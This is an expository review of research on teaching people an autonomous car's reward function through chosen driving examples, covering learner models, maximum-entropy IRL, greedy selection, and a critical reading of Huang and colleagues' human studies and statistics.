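Showing both scenes again would help only the probabilistic learner, because the deterministic learner would reject nothing new. The probabilistic learner would multiply by the same likelihoods a second time, and its belief in 0.4 would rise to 0.53. A person might well notice more on a second viewing, but the formula gives a repeated scene as much weight as a new one with the same distances.

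The reward-based learner learns so little from scene B because the options are nearly tied for a car with r = 0.1. An exact learner can reject a value just as firmly after a near tie as after a scene with a large difference in reward. Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm therefore favoured near ties, but a person who judges rewards roughly may see no reason to reject the nearby weights after a near tie.

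Euclidean distance gives a different result for the same two scenes. Suppose merging ahead and merging behind put the car 15 metres apart on average, and the learner's tolerance is 5 metres. In scene B, a car with r = 0.1 would have been an average of 15 metres from where the learner saw it, so the learner rejects 0.1 even though the costs are almost equal. Scene A rules out r = 1 and r = 2, which leaves only the true value. A strategy-based learner reaches the same conclusion. The two scenes therefore work as well as possible for learners who use either of these distances, but rather poorly for a learner who uses the third.

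The agreement with the exact learner comes from the car having only two options in each scene. If it could merge with a gap of any size, a car with r = 0.45 might leave a gap half a metre larger than a car with r = 0.4. An exact learner could use this difference to tell them apart, but a Euclidean learner with a tolerance of 5 metres could not. A strategy-based learner would keep every value of r from 1/7 to 2/3.

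### The link to maximum-entropy IRL

The learner who uses reward distance with a probabilistic effect closely resembles a well-known IRL algorithm. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to infer rewards from people whose behaviour is imperfect. Many probability distributions over trajectories match the feature totals in such behaviour on average. From these they choose the one with the highest entropy, which favours no trajectory beyond what the match requires. The probability of a trajectory is then

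P(ξ|θ) = e^(θ·φ(ξ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of e^(θ·φ) over all possible trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally probable, and the probability rises exponentially with reward.

Some earlier methods, including Ramachandran and Amir's, assign probabilities to single actions instead of whole trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues show how this can go wrong using three equally good paths between two points, two of which begin with the same action and divide later. A model that assigns equal probabilities to the options at each step gives the separate path 50% and the other two 25% each. With maximum entropy, each path gets a third. Huang and colleagues follow Ziebart's group in comparing whole trajectories, so a manoeuvre doesn't seem less probable just because it involves more choices.

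The two uses of the formula attribute the mistakes to different people. Ziebart and colleagues assume that the demonstrator makes mistakes and that the machine watching has the correct figure for how often. In Huang's method, the robot drives optimally and the person watching it makes mistakes in judging what they see. A passenger who isn't sure they would recognise the best trajectory can end up with much the same beliefs as one who thinks the car sometimes drives badly.

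Ziebart and colleagues tested the formula on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. After learning from a fifth of the trips, the model predicted routes that shared, on average, 79% of their distance with the routes the drivers took on the remaining trips. Predicting the fastest route achieved 72%. This supports the formula as a description of how drivers choose routes, but it isn't evidence about how a passenger judges somebody else's driving.

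The mathematical match isn't perfect either. Huang and colleagues call the models equivalent because the reward distance adds only one term to the exponent, the score of the best trajectory under θ. That term is the same for every trajectory, but it varies with θ, and the learner compares values of θ. The standard algorithm has to account for such variation. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the log-likelihood as the trajectory's reward minus log Z, where Z depends on the weights. The match becomes exact if the learner divides e^(−λd) by its sum over all trajectories. Huang and colleagues skipped this step in their experiments because they found that it made very little difference.

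Including the division makes a modest difference in the merging example. With λ still at 5, the final beliefs in r = 0.1, 0.4, 1 and 2 are 0.34, 0.42, 0.22 and 0.02. The beliefs after scene A differ more. An error-prone driver with r = 0.1 would merge ahead there 85% of the time, and one with r = 0.4 would 69% of the time. Seeing the car merge ahead therefore makes 0.1 the most likely value, with a belief of 0.46 against 0.38 for 0.4. Without the division, the learner believes in both equally, since merging ahead is optimal for either.

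Leaving out the division could cause more trouble if the candidates included weights close to zero. Such weights give all trajectories nearly the same score, so every reward distance is close to 0 and every likelihood is close to 1. No example could then lower the learner's belief in them relative to the true weights. With the division, the learner would expect a car with these weights to choose between two merges almost at random. Each merge would have a likelihood of about one half, and the learner would gradually come to favour the true weights. The merging example avoids the problem by fixing the weight on delay at 1.

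The scale of the weights affects reward distance in either version. Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change how the car drives, but it makes the reward distances ten times as large, so the learner judges the larger weights much more strictly. Euclidean and strategy distances depend only on the trajectories, so they are the same for both sets of weights. When Huang and colleagues tested the models on people, people learned best from the examples chosen for the learner with Euclidean distance and a deterministic effect.

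## Choosing which situations to show

A robot with a model of how a person learns can predict how any set of examples would change that person's beliefs. It can then search for the environments that would leave the person believing most strongly in its true weights. If ξ₁, …, ξₙ are the robot's optimal trajectories in environments E₁, …, Eₙ, the robot chooses the environments to

maximise P(θ* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ).

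It doesn't choose the trajectories separately because, apart from ties, θ* already determines the best one in each environment.

### A grid world where only the start varies

Huang introduces the problem with a small grid world, where the robot can choose only its starting square. The grid has a dark blue goal worth 10 points, a light blue goal worth 1 point, and grey squares worth −10 points each. White squares are worth nothing. The person doesn't know which goal is worth 10 points or whether grey squares carry a penalty, so there are four candidate sets of weights.

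Points lose 10% of their value with every step the robot takes to reach them. This is the robot's only reason to hurry. Ten points are worth about 6.6 if they are four steps away and about 4.3 if they are eight.

The best starting point to show is the white square closest to the light blue goal. From there, the robot skips the nearby goal and walks around the grey squares to the dark blue goal. The person can infer that the dark blue goal is worth much more and that grey squares are bad. If the robot instead starts next to the dark blue goal, it steps straight into it, and the person learns nothing about the grey squares.

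The detour is informative only because the robot could have taken a shorter path. It avoids the grey squares, so its score is the same whether they carry a 10-point penalty or none. But without a penalty, the robot would have scored more by cutting across them. Huang's learner in this example gives each trajectory a probability proportional to e raised to its discounted score. It can learn about the penalty only if it divides by the sum of these exponentials over all possible trajectories, a step that Huang and colleagues skipped in their driving experiments. They could skip it there because those learners compare the robot's trajectory with the best one under each candidate reward function.

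### The greedy algorithm

In the driving experiments, the robot had 21,216 environments to choose from. They can form about 5 × 10³⁶ different sets of ten, far too many to compare, so Huang and colleagues add environments one at a time:

1. They sample candidate weights at random and give the learner equal belief in each.
2. They compute the optimal trajectory in every environment for each candidate and for the robot's true weights.
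3. For each environment, they use the learner model to calculate how strongly the person would believe in θ* after also seeing the robot's trajectory there.
4. They add the environment that gives the strongest belief, and update the learner's beliefs.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until they have ten examples or no environment would strengthen the belief further.

Most of the computation is in the second step. With 1,000 candidates, that step requires about 21 million optimal trajectories. Huang computed these in advance, along with the distances between them, and could then select the examples for any of the approximate learners in less than a minute.

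For example, the merging car with r = 0.4 can show scene A, scene B or the empty lane to someone who thinks r could be 0.1, 0.4, 1 or 2. An exact learner's belief in 0.4 would rise from 1/4 to 1/2 after scene A, but only to 1/3 after scene B, and not at all after the empty lane. The algorithm therefore picks scene A first, then scene B, and then stops because the learner is certain.

The learner with reward distance, a probabilistic effect and λ = 5 gets a different sequence. Scene A again comes first and raises the learner's belief in the value 0.4 to 0.42. Showing scene A a second time would raise that belief to 0.47, while scene B would raise it only to 0.45, so the algorithm picks scene A again. Scene B comes third and raises the belief to 0.50. Each repeat lowers the belief in the wrong values a little more, so the algorithm would continue until it had ten examples, all showing scene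 A or scene B.

### How good is the greedy set?

Huang and colleagues argue that greedy selection is near-optimal for a deterministic learner that starts with equal belief in every candidate. This learner spreads belief equally over the candidates it hasn't rejected, so its belief in θ* is 1 divided by the number that remain. The best set of examples is therefore the one that makes the learner reject the most candidates.

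The number of rejected candidates never falls as examples are added, and it has diminishing returns (*submodularity*), just like the volume removed in Cakmak and Lopes's method. The same theorem therefore guarantees that the greedy set rejects at least about 63% as many candidates as the best set of the same size.

The guarantee doesn't apply to the learner's belief in θ*. The 2017 paper claims diminishing returns for this belief, but the merging scenes are a counterexample. Scene B raises an exact learner's belief in r = 0.4 from 1/4 to 1/3 if shown first, but from 1/2 to 1 if shown after scene A. The thesis corrects this by counting rejected candidates instead.

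Neither work calculates what the guarantee implies for the learner's belief in the true weights, θ*. Suppose there are 100 candidates and the best set of examples would reject all 99 wrong ones, leaving the learner certain of θ*. The greedy set is guaranteed to reject only 63 of them, which could leave 37 candidates and a belief in θ* of 1/37, or less than 3%.

A smaller case shows how greedy selection goes wrong. Suppose there are twelve wrong candidates and the robot may show two scenes. One scene would reject six of the candidates, another would reject the other six, and a third would reject eight, four from each group. The greedy algorithm starts with the scene that rejects eight, and whichever scene it adds next, two wrong candidates remain. It has rejected ten of the twelve, 83% as many as the best pair would, but the learner's belief in θ* is 1/3 instead of 1. One more scene would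 reject the last two.

The theorem is more useful for working out how many extra examples the greedy algorithm might need. Its general form guarantees that ℓ greedy picks achieve at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/k) of what the best k examples would. If three well-chosen examples could reject 999 wrong candidates, the greedy algorithm would be guaranteed to do the same with 21, but that is more than twice the limit of ten.

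Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, proved a guarantee of this kind for learners who may never completely reject a rule. They wanted to train online workers to label images, for example as butterflies or moths. In their model, a worker keeps one rule in mind until an example contradicts it, then switches to another at random, favouring rules that fit the examples so far. This is close to Vul and colleagues' suggestion that people often consider only one or a few possibilities.

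A worker's beliefs have to add up to 1, so Singla and colleagues work with the products of prior and likelihood before the worker divides them by their sum. Each example shrinks the products for the rules it contradicts, and these reductions do have diminishing returns. They prove that the greedy algorithm reaches any achievable target for the worker's average error with a nearly minimal number of examples, though the minimum they compare it with is for a much stricter target. With 100 equally likely rules and a target of 5%, the greedy algorithm needs at most about 7.6 times as many examples as the smallest set that would bring the error down to 0.025%.

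Huang and colleagues' argument also applies to a probabilistic learner who skips the division over trajectories. The robot drives exactly as θ* predicts, so the distance for θ* is always zero and its likelihood is always 1. Belief in θ* can rise only when the products for the wrong weights shrink. The 63% guarantee therefore applies to the total amount by which they shrink, whatever the prior. Huang and colleagues could have claimed this too, although it constrains the final belief as little as the guarantee for the deterministic learner does.

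Singla and colleagues also weight each wrong rule by how many images it would mislabel. Huang and colleagues don't weight candidates this way, so their algorithm treats r = 0.45 as just as wrong as r = 2, even though a passenger who believed r was 0.45 would still predict most merges correctly. Weighting the candidates by how badly they mispredict the car would stop the algorithm from using examples on differences that hardly matter to a passenger.

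### The driving simulator

Huang and colleagues tried the method on a simulated three-lane highway with one other car. The autonomous car always starts in the middle lane at the same speed, and it has to either merge into the right lane or keep driving forward. It controls its acceleration and how fast its steering angle changes.

The environments differ in the autonomous car's goal and in the other car's lane, position and speed. The other car starts between 100 and 240 units of distance ahead or behind, and in most environments it changes speed during the first two seconds. The possible combinations make up the 21,216 environments, which fall into four classes:

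| Class | Where the other car starts | What the autonomous car can do | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | In the right lane, which the autonomous car must enter | Merge ahead or merge behind | 3,536 |
| Braking | Ahead in the middle lane | Stay behind or change lanes to pass | 1,768 |
| Tailgating | Behind in the middle lane | Change lanes or speed up | 1,768 |
| Other | Out of the way | Reach its goal without interacting | 14,144 |

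The other car is out of the way in exactly two-thirds of the environments, so someone shown random scenes would see mostly uneventful driving.

The reward has five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, deviation from the starting speed, turning, and distance from the goal. Closeness falls off with distance more slowly in front of and behind the other car than to its sides, so the autonomous car has more reason to avoid being just behind another car than being the same distance to one side of it.

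The true weights are −64 for closeness, −0.1 for acceleration, −1 for deviation from the starting speed, −0.1 for turning and −0.5 for distance from the goal. The size of the closeness weight can't be compared with the others, because Huang and colleagues rescaled the other four features to run from 0 to 1 but left closeness on its own scale. Despite the large weight on closeness, they describe the car as not overly cautious about other cars.

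The learner starts by treating 1,000 randomly sampled sets of weights as equally likely. That isn't many for five features, since a regular grid of about that size would have only four values for each weight. A simulated learner who becomes certain of θ* has ruled out the other sampled candidates, but may not have determined the five weights precisely.

### Setting the learner's tolerance

Somebody has to choose the tolerance τ of a deterministic approximate learner, or the rate λ of a probabilistic one, before the robot can select examples. The learner learns almost nothing from any example if τ is too large or λ is too small, and learns everything from one or two examples if τ is too small or λ is too large.

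Huang and colleagues chose these numbers without fitting them to data from people. They reasoned that people learn imperfectly from examples and so should benefit from seeing several. For each learner model, they tried every power of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. They kept the values for which the examples after the first raised the belief in θ* by at least 0.1 in total, then chose the one that gave the most distinct examples.

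This is a reasonable way to get a usable teaching sequence, but it assumes that people need several examples, so the length of the sequences isn't evidence that they do. Powers of ten are also very coarse. In the merging example, after the probabilistic learner with reward distance sees scenes A and B once each, its belief in r = 0.4 is 0.31 if λ is 1, 0.53 if λ is 10, and 0.95 if λ is 100. These values describe very different passengers, and the rule gives no basis for choosing among them except how many examples each would need.

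### What the simulated learners learned

For the exact learner, the algorithm selected a single example. In that example's environment, every other candidate reward function would have produced driving at least slightly different from the robot's, so the learner could reject them all at once. A passenger would have to notice the same slight differences to learn as much. For the approximate learners, the algorithm selected longer sequences of up to eight examples.

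Huang and colleagues then showed every sequence to every simulated learner and recorded its final belief in θ*. For comparison, they added a sequence of eight random environments. To avoid a lucky or unlucky draw, they generated 1,000 random sequences, ranked them by how much an exact learner would learn from them, and used the middle one.

The exact learner did equally well with every sequence, including the random one. In contrast, Cakmak and Lopes's simulated learner needed many more demonstrations when their starting points were random. The results may differ because Cakmak and Lopes's robot moved around a small map, where many different weights lead to the same path. A car can vary its speed and steering continuously, so even the way it turns into an empty lane probably reveals something about its weights to a learner that can measure it exactly. Huang and colleagues take their result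 as a sign that the exact learner is a poor model of people, who probably learn more from some examples than from others.

The approximate learners learned very little from the random sequence. Each learned best from the sequence selected for it, as expected, because the algorithm had chosen those examples to raise that learner's belief. More usefully, the sequences selected for learners with Euclidean distance, whether deterministic or probabilistic, also worked well for the other learners.

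Huang and colleagues don't explain why. A likely reason is that a Euclidean learner needs scenes in which a car with the wrong weights would end up somewhere visibly different. Such a car has often also chosen a different strategy, such as merging behind instead of ahead, so a strategy-based learner would reject its weights too.

The way a passenger learns is unknown to the robot, so a sequence that suits several kinds of learner is safer. However, the simulated learners all had the right features and the same candidates, which real passengers might not have. After the first tests on people, Huang and colleagues changed the selection to also cover the car's different strategies.

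### Changing the motion instead of the scene

A teacher can keep the scene the same and change the motion instead, as people often do when they demonstrate something. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented at a conference in 2016) gives the example of a cook who makes sure a beginner sees them wash their hands after touching raw chicken.

Their model has three parts. A person who is only doing a task tends to choose actions that bring high reward. An observer who assumes this uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function R from the path. A person who is showing the task anticipates the observer's inference and favours paths that make it come out right:

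P(path | R) ∝ (the observer's belief in R after seeing the path)^α.

When α is 0, the teacher picks paths at random, and as α grows, increasingly favours the most convincing ones. The formula does not penalise long paths, so the model predicts that teachers will sometimes go in loops to repeat an informative move.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. One goal was up and to the right of the start, and another was in the lower right corner. Someone heading for the upper goal could go up first or right first, but going right first could also mean heading for the lower one. For two of the three goals, the researchers counted how often people entered from the more revealing side. Reaching the goal would have revealed its location anyway, but people who were showing it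 to a partner entered from that side in an average of 1.8 out of 3 trials per goal, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it.

The second experiment is closer to teaching a reward function. Another 58 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. People only doing the task took efficient routes. People demonstrating it went out of their way to step on several safe colours, and stayed on them even when they could have used white tiles, which were always safe. They also revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. A standard IRL algorithm, which had no information about who was teaching, recovered the rewards more accurately from the demonstrators' paths.

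These teachers could exaggerate without losing points, because safe tiles were worth 0 points and extra steps carried no penalty. The two groups therefore won about the same number of points. However, an observer who sees somebody keep circling over orange tiles could wrongly conclude that orange earns points. Ho and colleagues prevented the IRL algorithm from making this mistake by not letting it give a positive reward to any tile except the goal.

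A car that exaggerates gives up some reward and can mislead a passenger who assumes that it is driving optimally. Suppose the car with r = 0.4 merges ahead in scene B to show that it isn't timid. Merging ahead is optimal there only if r is below 1/7, so an exact learner would reject the true value and conclude that r is 0.1. The car avoids this risk if it drives optimally and changes the scene instead, because no exact learner can reject θ* after seeing behaviour that is optimal under θ*.

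Huang treats optimal driving as a simplification, and notes that a robot that controls its environment could both choose the scene and exaggerate its motion. For a robot that can't finish a task, for example because an object is too heavy to lift, she doesn't change the scene but has the robot exaggerate its attempt, so that people can see what it was trying to do and why it failed.

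## What people learned from the chosen driving examples

After testing the selected scenes on simulated learners, Huang and colleagues tested them on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant watched the simulated car drive in one or more scenes and then had to recognise its driving in new ones.

The main study had six groups. Five each saw the sequence that the algorithm had selected for one of the five approximate learners, and the sixth saw the single scene it had selected for the exact learner. Nobody saw more than one sequence, because they all illustrate the same reward function and learning from one would have carried over to the next. Huang and colleagues predicted that people would score higher if the algorithm allowed for their rough judgement, but not which of the five models would produce the improvement.

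At the end, Huang and colleagues asked participants what the car's two possible goals had been (merging right and driving forward). Of the 191 participants, 30 answered incorrectly. The researchers excluded them for not paying attention, which left 161, or about 27 per group.

### How the test worked

Huang and colleagues used a recognition test to measure what people had learned, because people can't be expected to write down a set of weights. Asking them to drive the way they think the car would drive doesn't work well either, because people find it harder to drive like somebody else than like themselves.

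The test had six new scenes, two each from the merging, braking and tailgating classes. In each class, the car followed one strategy in the first scene and the other strategy in the second. For every scene, participants saw four trajectories, two for each strategy, and picked the one they thought best matched the car's driving style. They also rated their confidence in each trajectory from 1 to 7.

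The score for a scene is the person's confidence in their choice if it is correct, and minus that confidence if it is wrong. A wrong choice made with a confidence of 6 therefore scores −6, while one made with a confidence of 1 scores −1. The larger penalty makes sense because a safety driver who is confidently wrong about the car is in more danger than one who has doubts.

A person who guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, so at a steady confidence of 4 they average a score of −2. A person who always knows which strategy the car will use, but can't tell the two versions of it apart, is right half the time and averages zero at any steady confidence. The charts in Huang's thesis show the group averages on a scale from −2.5 to 1.5. At a steady confidence of 5, an average of 1.5 would mean picking the right trajectory 65% of the time, so even the best group probably couldn't predict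 the car reliably.

The score also combines accuracy and confidence in one number, so two people who are right equally often can score differently. Suppose two people each get three of the six scenes right. One gives a confidence of 6 to the right answers and 2 to the wrong ones, and averages 2. The other gives 4 to everything and averages 0. Huang and colleagues analyse only the combined score, so we can't tell whether the better sequences helped people to be right more often or only to know when they were right.

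Huang and colleagues chose test scenes in which the car could plausibly do many different things, and in which the three wrong trajectories scored clearly worse than the right one under the car's true weights. Recognising the car's driving among four options is presumably easier than predicting it without any, as a passenger would have to. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) describes a more direct test of prediction, in a grid world and an HIV simulator. Participants saw a summary of an agent's behaviour and then had to select the action it would take in states the summary had left out.

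### Which examples worked best

The group that scored best saw scenes the algorithm had selected for the learner with Euclidean distance and a deterministic effect. This learner rejects a set of weights only if those weights would have put the car somewhere clearly different from where the example shows it. The group did better than the one that saw the single scene selected for the exact learner (p = 0.025). If the two sets of examples were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 2.5% of the time.

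Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one, even though people saw more scenes with them. Huang and colleagues conclude that allowing for people's rough judgement helps only if the model of that judgement is right.

They also compared the approximate models with each other. Scores differed somewhat by type of distance, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Euclidean distance did best and reward distance worst. Huang and colleagues suggest that people keep a possible reward function in mind if it would have produced driving that looks similar to the example, whatever reward that driving would have earned. Strategy distance may have done worse than Euclidean distance because people notice differences within a strategy.

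Whether effects were deterministic or probabilistic made no reliable difference. Deterministic models did very slightly better on average, perhaps because remembering what is still possible is easier than tracking a probability for everything.

These explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested the theories only indirectly, by comparing sequences of scenes. Each learner model supplied one sequence, which everyone in its group saw. The p-values account for chance differences between the people in each group but not for luck in the scenes, so a sequence could have done well because one of its scenes happened to resemble a test scene. The sequences for Euclidean learners had also worked well on other kinds of simulated learners, so people might have learned from them without judging by Euclidean distance.

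The order of the scenes could matter too. Participants saw them in the order the greedy algorithm picked them, which generally puts the most informative scene first. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead makes its demonstrations gradually more informative and more difficult, following educational research on scaffolding. Huang and colleagues showed each sequence in only one order, so their results don't show which order is better for teaching a driving style.

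Huang and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of scenes and the scores (r = 0.03), so the differences probably don't come from some groups seeing more scenes than others.

### Comparison with scenes the car happens to meet

The exact learner's single scene is a weak comparison, so Huang and colleagues ran a follow-up to test whether the chosen scenes teach more than ordinary watching does. They recruited 33 people and kept 28. Each person watched the car drive in eight randomly chosen environments. This matched the number of scenes in the longest selected sequence, to give random examples a fair chance.

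The people taught with the best model scored higher than the random group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The exact learner's scene seemed worse than random ones.

This result is disappointing for the method, because random scenes should be easy to outperform. On average, only two or three of eight random scenes involve any interaction with the other car. Braking scenes make up a twelfth of the environments, so about half of all random sequences of eight contain none.

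It is also unclear how typical the random sequence was. It was the middle one of 1,000 when ranked by how much an exact learner would learn, but it already made the simulated exact learner certain of the true weights. Every sequence ranked above it must therefore have tied with it, so its rank doesn't show that it was about averagely useful to people.

Every group saw examples before taking the test, so the study did not measure how well people do with only their own expectations about driving. It used a single reward function, for a car that isn't overly cautious, and anyone who already expected a car to drive that way could have scored well without learning anything. If Huang and colleagues had also taught a second, timid driving style, they could have checked whether people's answers changed with the examples.

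### When people see only one strategy

When Huang and colleagues looked at the test scenes separately, they found that people tended to do well on a scene if they had already seen the car use the correct strategy for it. If they had seen only the opposite strategy in that type of scene, they did worse than if they had seen neither. People who had seen the car merge ahead but never behind tended to think it would always merge ahead.

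To measure this, Huang and colleagues counted the *helpful* examples for each strategy. Let A be the correct strategy in a test scene and B its opposite, and let n_A and n_B be the number of times a sequence shows each. Then

helpful examples for A = n_A if n_A is above 0, and −n_B otherwise.

The table applies this to three possible sequences of merging scenes:

| Scenes shown | Helpful examples when the car merges ahead | Helpful examples when it merges behind |
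|---|---|---|
| Three merges ahead | 3 | −3 |
| One merge ahead, one behind | 1 | 1 |
| No merges | 0 | 0 |

The number of helpful examples correlated strongly with the scores (r = 0.83). This may also explain why the total number of scenes hardly mattered. Each extra merge ahead adds a helpful example for one test but takes one away from the other, as long as people haven't seen the car merge behind. So three merges ahead are no better overall than no merges, while one merge ahead and one behind are better than either.

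The correlation is less impressive than it looks. It relates a group's average score on one test scene to the number of helpful examples that group had seen. Averaging over more than 20 people removes most of the differences between individuals, so one passenger's score would be much harder to predict. Huang and colleagues' p-value of 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ is consistent with 42 such averages, from seven groups and six test scenes. The calculation treats these averages as independent, although each group contributed six. Huang and colleagues also defined a helpful example after seeing the pattern in the same scores, so the definition was bound to fit them fairly well.

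Even so, the pattern is a problem for the original method. The algorithm selects scenes that raise a learner's belief in the true weights, and it may show only one strategy if scenes with that strategy do this well enough. Some of the chosen sequences left people worse prepared for part of the test, whether they were copying what they had seen or drawing the wrong conclusion about the weights.

### Adding coverage

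The remedy is to make sure that people see every strategy the car uses, which Huang and colleagues call *coverage*. They add a second term to what the algorithm maximises:

P(θ* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) + ν × (number of different strategies shown).

The multiplier ν is 0 while another scene would noticeably raise the learner's belief in θ*, so the algorithm begins exactly as before. Once no scene would, ν becomes 1. Showing a new strategy then adds 1 to the total, far more than any remaining gain in belief could, so the algorithm starts choosing scenes that show the missing strategies. If several scenes show a missing strategy, it picks the one that is most informative under the learner model.

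Someone first has to divide the car's possible trajectories into strategies. The simulator has eight, two in each class of environment. In the uneventful class, the car can either merge into an empty lane or drive straight on. Such a list is easy to make for a highway with one other car, but a robot in a crowded hotel lobby would need a much longer one.

For the coverage study, Huang and colleagues recruited 63 people in two new groups and kept 53 of them. One group saw the best model's sequence with coverage added. The other saw one random scene for each of the eight strategies. Huang and colleagues compared both groups with the random group and the best model's group from the earlier studies.

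The people who saw the best model's sequence with coverage had the highest average of the four groups. The table gives all the direct comparisons between two groups that Huang and colleagues report, across the three studies:

| Group with the higher average | Compared with | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | Exact learner's scene | 0.025 |
| Best model | Random scenes | 0.23 |
| Random scenes with coverage | Random scenes | 0.159 |
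| Best model with coverage | Random scenes | 0.049 |

These numbers don't show that coverage and the learner model are both useful. Huang and colleagues infer this because neither was enough on its own to beat random scenes significantly, but with groups this small, p-values of 0.049 and 0.159 can easily come from two sequences that are about equally good. Showing that the learner model adds something to coverage would require comparing the two groups with coverage directly, and the paper reports no such test.

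The paper does report an overall test of whether coverage raised scores, with or without the learner model. The printed result is F(1,107) = 1.82, p = .07, but these numbers don't match. An F value of 1.82 with that many people gives a p-value of about 0.18. If 1.82 is instead a t value, a related statistic, the p-value is about 0.07, so the paper most likely mislabels a t value as F. Huang's thesis repeats the figures two years later. Even if the p-value is 0.07, the result is not statistically significant, and Huang and colleagues call it marginal.

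The test for differences between types of distance has a smaller oddity. It is reported as F(2,163), and the second number should be lower than the number of people compared. But only 161 people remained in the whole study, and this comparison excluded those who saw the exact learner's scene. Huang and colleagues may have counted the strategy-based group twice, once as deterministic and once as probabilistic, to fill all six combinations. If so, the test overstates how much data there was.

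### How much weight the results can bear

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't correct for testing several hypotheses. With more comparisons, at least one is likelier to look significant by chance. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. The researchers compared three groups with the random one, so the p-value of 0.049 for the best model with coverage becomes 0.147.

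The comparison with the exact learner has a related weakness. Huang and colleagues picked the best of five models by its scores, then used the same scores to test whether it beat the exact learner. The best of five groups usually owes some of its lead to luck. Correcting for this by multiplying the p-value by five raises it from 0.025 to 0.125. This correction is rather strict, but neither result would be significant even after a milder one.

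The result for coverage is more trustworthy in one respect. The people who saw the best model's sequence with coverage were new recruits, and Huang and colleagues had chosen the model before they had these people's scores, so the lead can't come from picking the luckiest group. However, the group that saw random examples, which they outscored, had taken part in a separate earlier study, so people weren't randomly assigned between the two groups. The groups were at least similar in average age, and Huang and colleagues excluded about 15% of the recruits in each study.

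The six test scenes also favour coverage, because the correct answer in each is a strategy that a sequence with coverage is guaranteed to show. A person could therefore improve by learning that the car sometimes uses one strategy and sometimes the other, without better understanding how it trades distance against speed. They would still have to work out which strategy applies in each scene, but the test can't show whether they did this by reasoning about the car's weights or by remembering a similar scene.

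All the scenes came from the same three-lane highway with one other car. The studies therefore support conclusions about new positions and speeds on that highway, but they don't show whether a person who had learned the car's style there would know what to expect at a junction or among pedestrians. The participants were also paid to watch a simulation and didn't ride in a car. A passenger who feels the car brake might learn more from each scene, or might be too alarmed to learn much.

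Huang and colleagues also called for coverage in a 2016 workshop abstract, but this isn't a second confirmation, because the abstract gives no separate data and may well describe an early version of the same studies. In the abstract of their 2019 journal article, they still claim that certain models help people anticipate the car, but they add that choosing the right model is key and that their candidate models don't fully capture how people extrapolate from examples.

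### Is it faster than watching?

The 2017 paper's stated aim is to help people anticipate a robot's behaviour "efficiently", but none of the studies measured time or how many examples people needed to reach a given score.

The successful group saw at least as many examples as the random group, since covering eight strategies takes at least eight scenes and the random group saw exactly eight. If the result holds up, people learned more from a similar number of scenes. The result doesn't show how long people would have to watch ordinary driving to learn as much.

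A rough calculation suggests that coverage could still greatly reduce the number of scenes people need to watch. If the car uses both strategies equally often within each class of environment, someone watching random scenes would need about 52, on average, to see all six strategies that involve the other car, because braking and tailgating scenes are so rare. With coverage, they would see all six within the first few scenes after the algorithm starts filling gaps. Real roads probably have an even larger share of uneventful driving than the simulator. However, seeing every strategy once did not by itself produce a significant improvement over eight random scenes, so 52 can't be taken as the number needed to understand the car.

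A teacher could also save time by skipping what a person already knows. Huang and colleagues fixed each sequence in advance and showed it to everyone in the group, regardless of what each person had understood so far. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) proposes choosing demonstrations based on what the user currently believes about the agent's reward. Someone who already expects the car to cut in would then need fewer scenes showing it.

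Researchers could measure how much time the chosen examples save by testing people after every few scenes and letting one group keep watching random driving until it scored as well as the group with chosen examples. The saving would be the difference in scenes or minutes. Researchers would also need to repeat the test some days later, because passengers have to remember how the car drives from one trip to the next, and all the participants in the 2017 studies took the test straight after the examples.

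## When the person learns differently from the model

The algorithm chooses examples for an assumed learner, but a real passenger may learn differently. In her thesis, Huang tested the method on simulated learners that differed from the assumed ones in which features they considered and how cautiously they rejected candidate weights. She also asked whether people use anything besides the reward function to predict what the car will do.

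### Overlooked features and extra caution

The simulated car's reward has five features. Huang created learners that ignore either acceleration or turning, like a passenger who doesn't notice sudden braking or an unnecessary lane change. Such a learner can't find all five true weights, so she counted it as correct if it learned the right trade-offs among the other four features.

These learners learned much less because they attributed the behaviour they saw to the wrong feature. Suppose the merging car with r = 0.4 also avoids hard acceleration. In a new scene, merging ahead has a closeness of 0.6, a delay of 0.1 and an acceleration penalty of 0.3, while merging behind has a closeness of 0.2, a delay of 0.3 and no acceleration penalty. The full costs are 0.64 and 0.38, so the car merges behind.

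A passenger who overlooks acceleration calculates that a car with r = 0.4 has a cost of 0.34 for merging ahead and 0.38 for merging behind, so they expect it to merge ahead. When it merges behind, they conclude that r must be above 0.5. They then see scene A, where acceleration makes no difference and the car merges ahead, so they conclude that r is below 2/3. If they started with the candidates 0.1, 0.4, 1 and 2, they have now ruled out all four, because none lies between 0.5 and 2/3.

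In the simulator, ignoring either acceleration or turning changed the optimal trajectory in half of the teaching scenes. Ignoring acceleration changed the strategy in 21% of scenes, and ignoring turning changed it in 14%. Almost no sequence of examples could then teach the exact learner, which rejects the right trade-offs if even one trajectory doesn't fit them perfectly.

The sequence selected for the learner with Euclidean distance and a deterministic effect held up slightly better than the others and was the most effective for learners that ignored acceleration. It had also worked best on people. Huang suggests that the people in her study may have overlooked acceleration too, since they watched the car on video and couldn't feel it brake. That is plausible, but the same sequence ranking first for both groups is only weak evidence for it.

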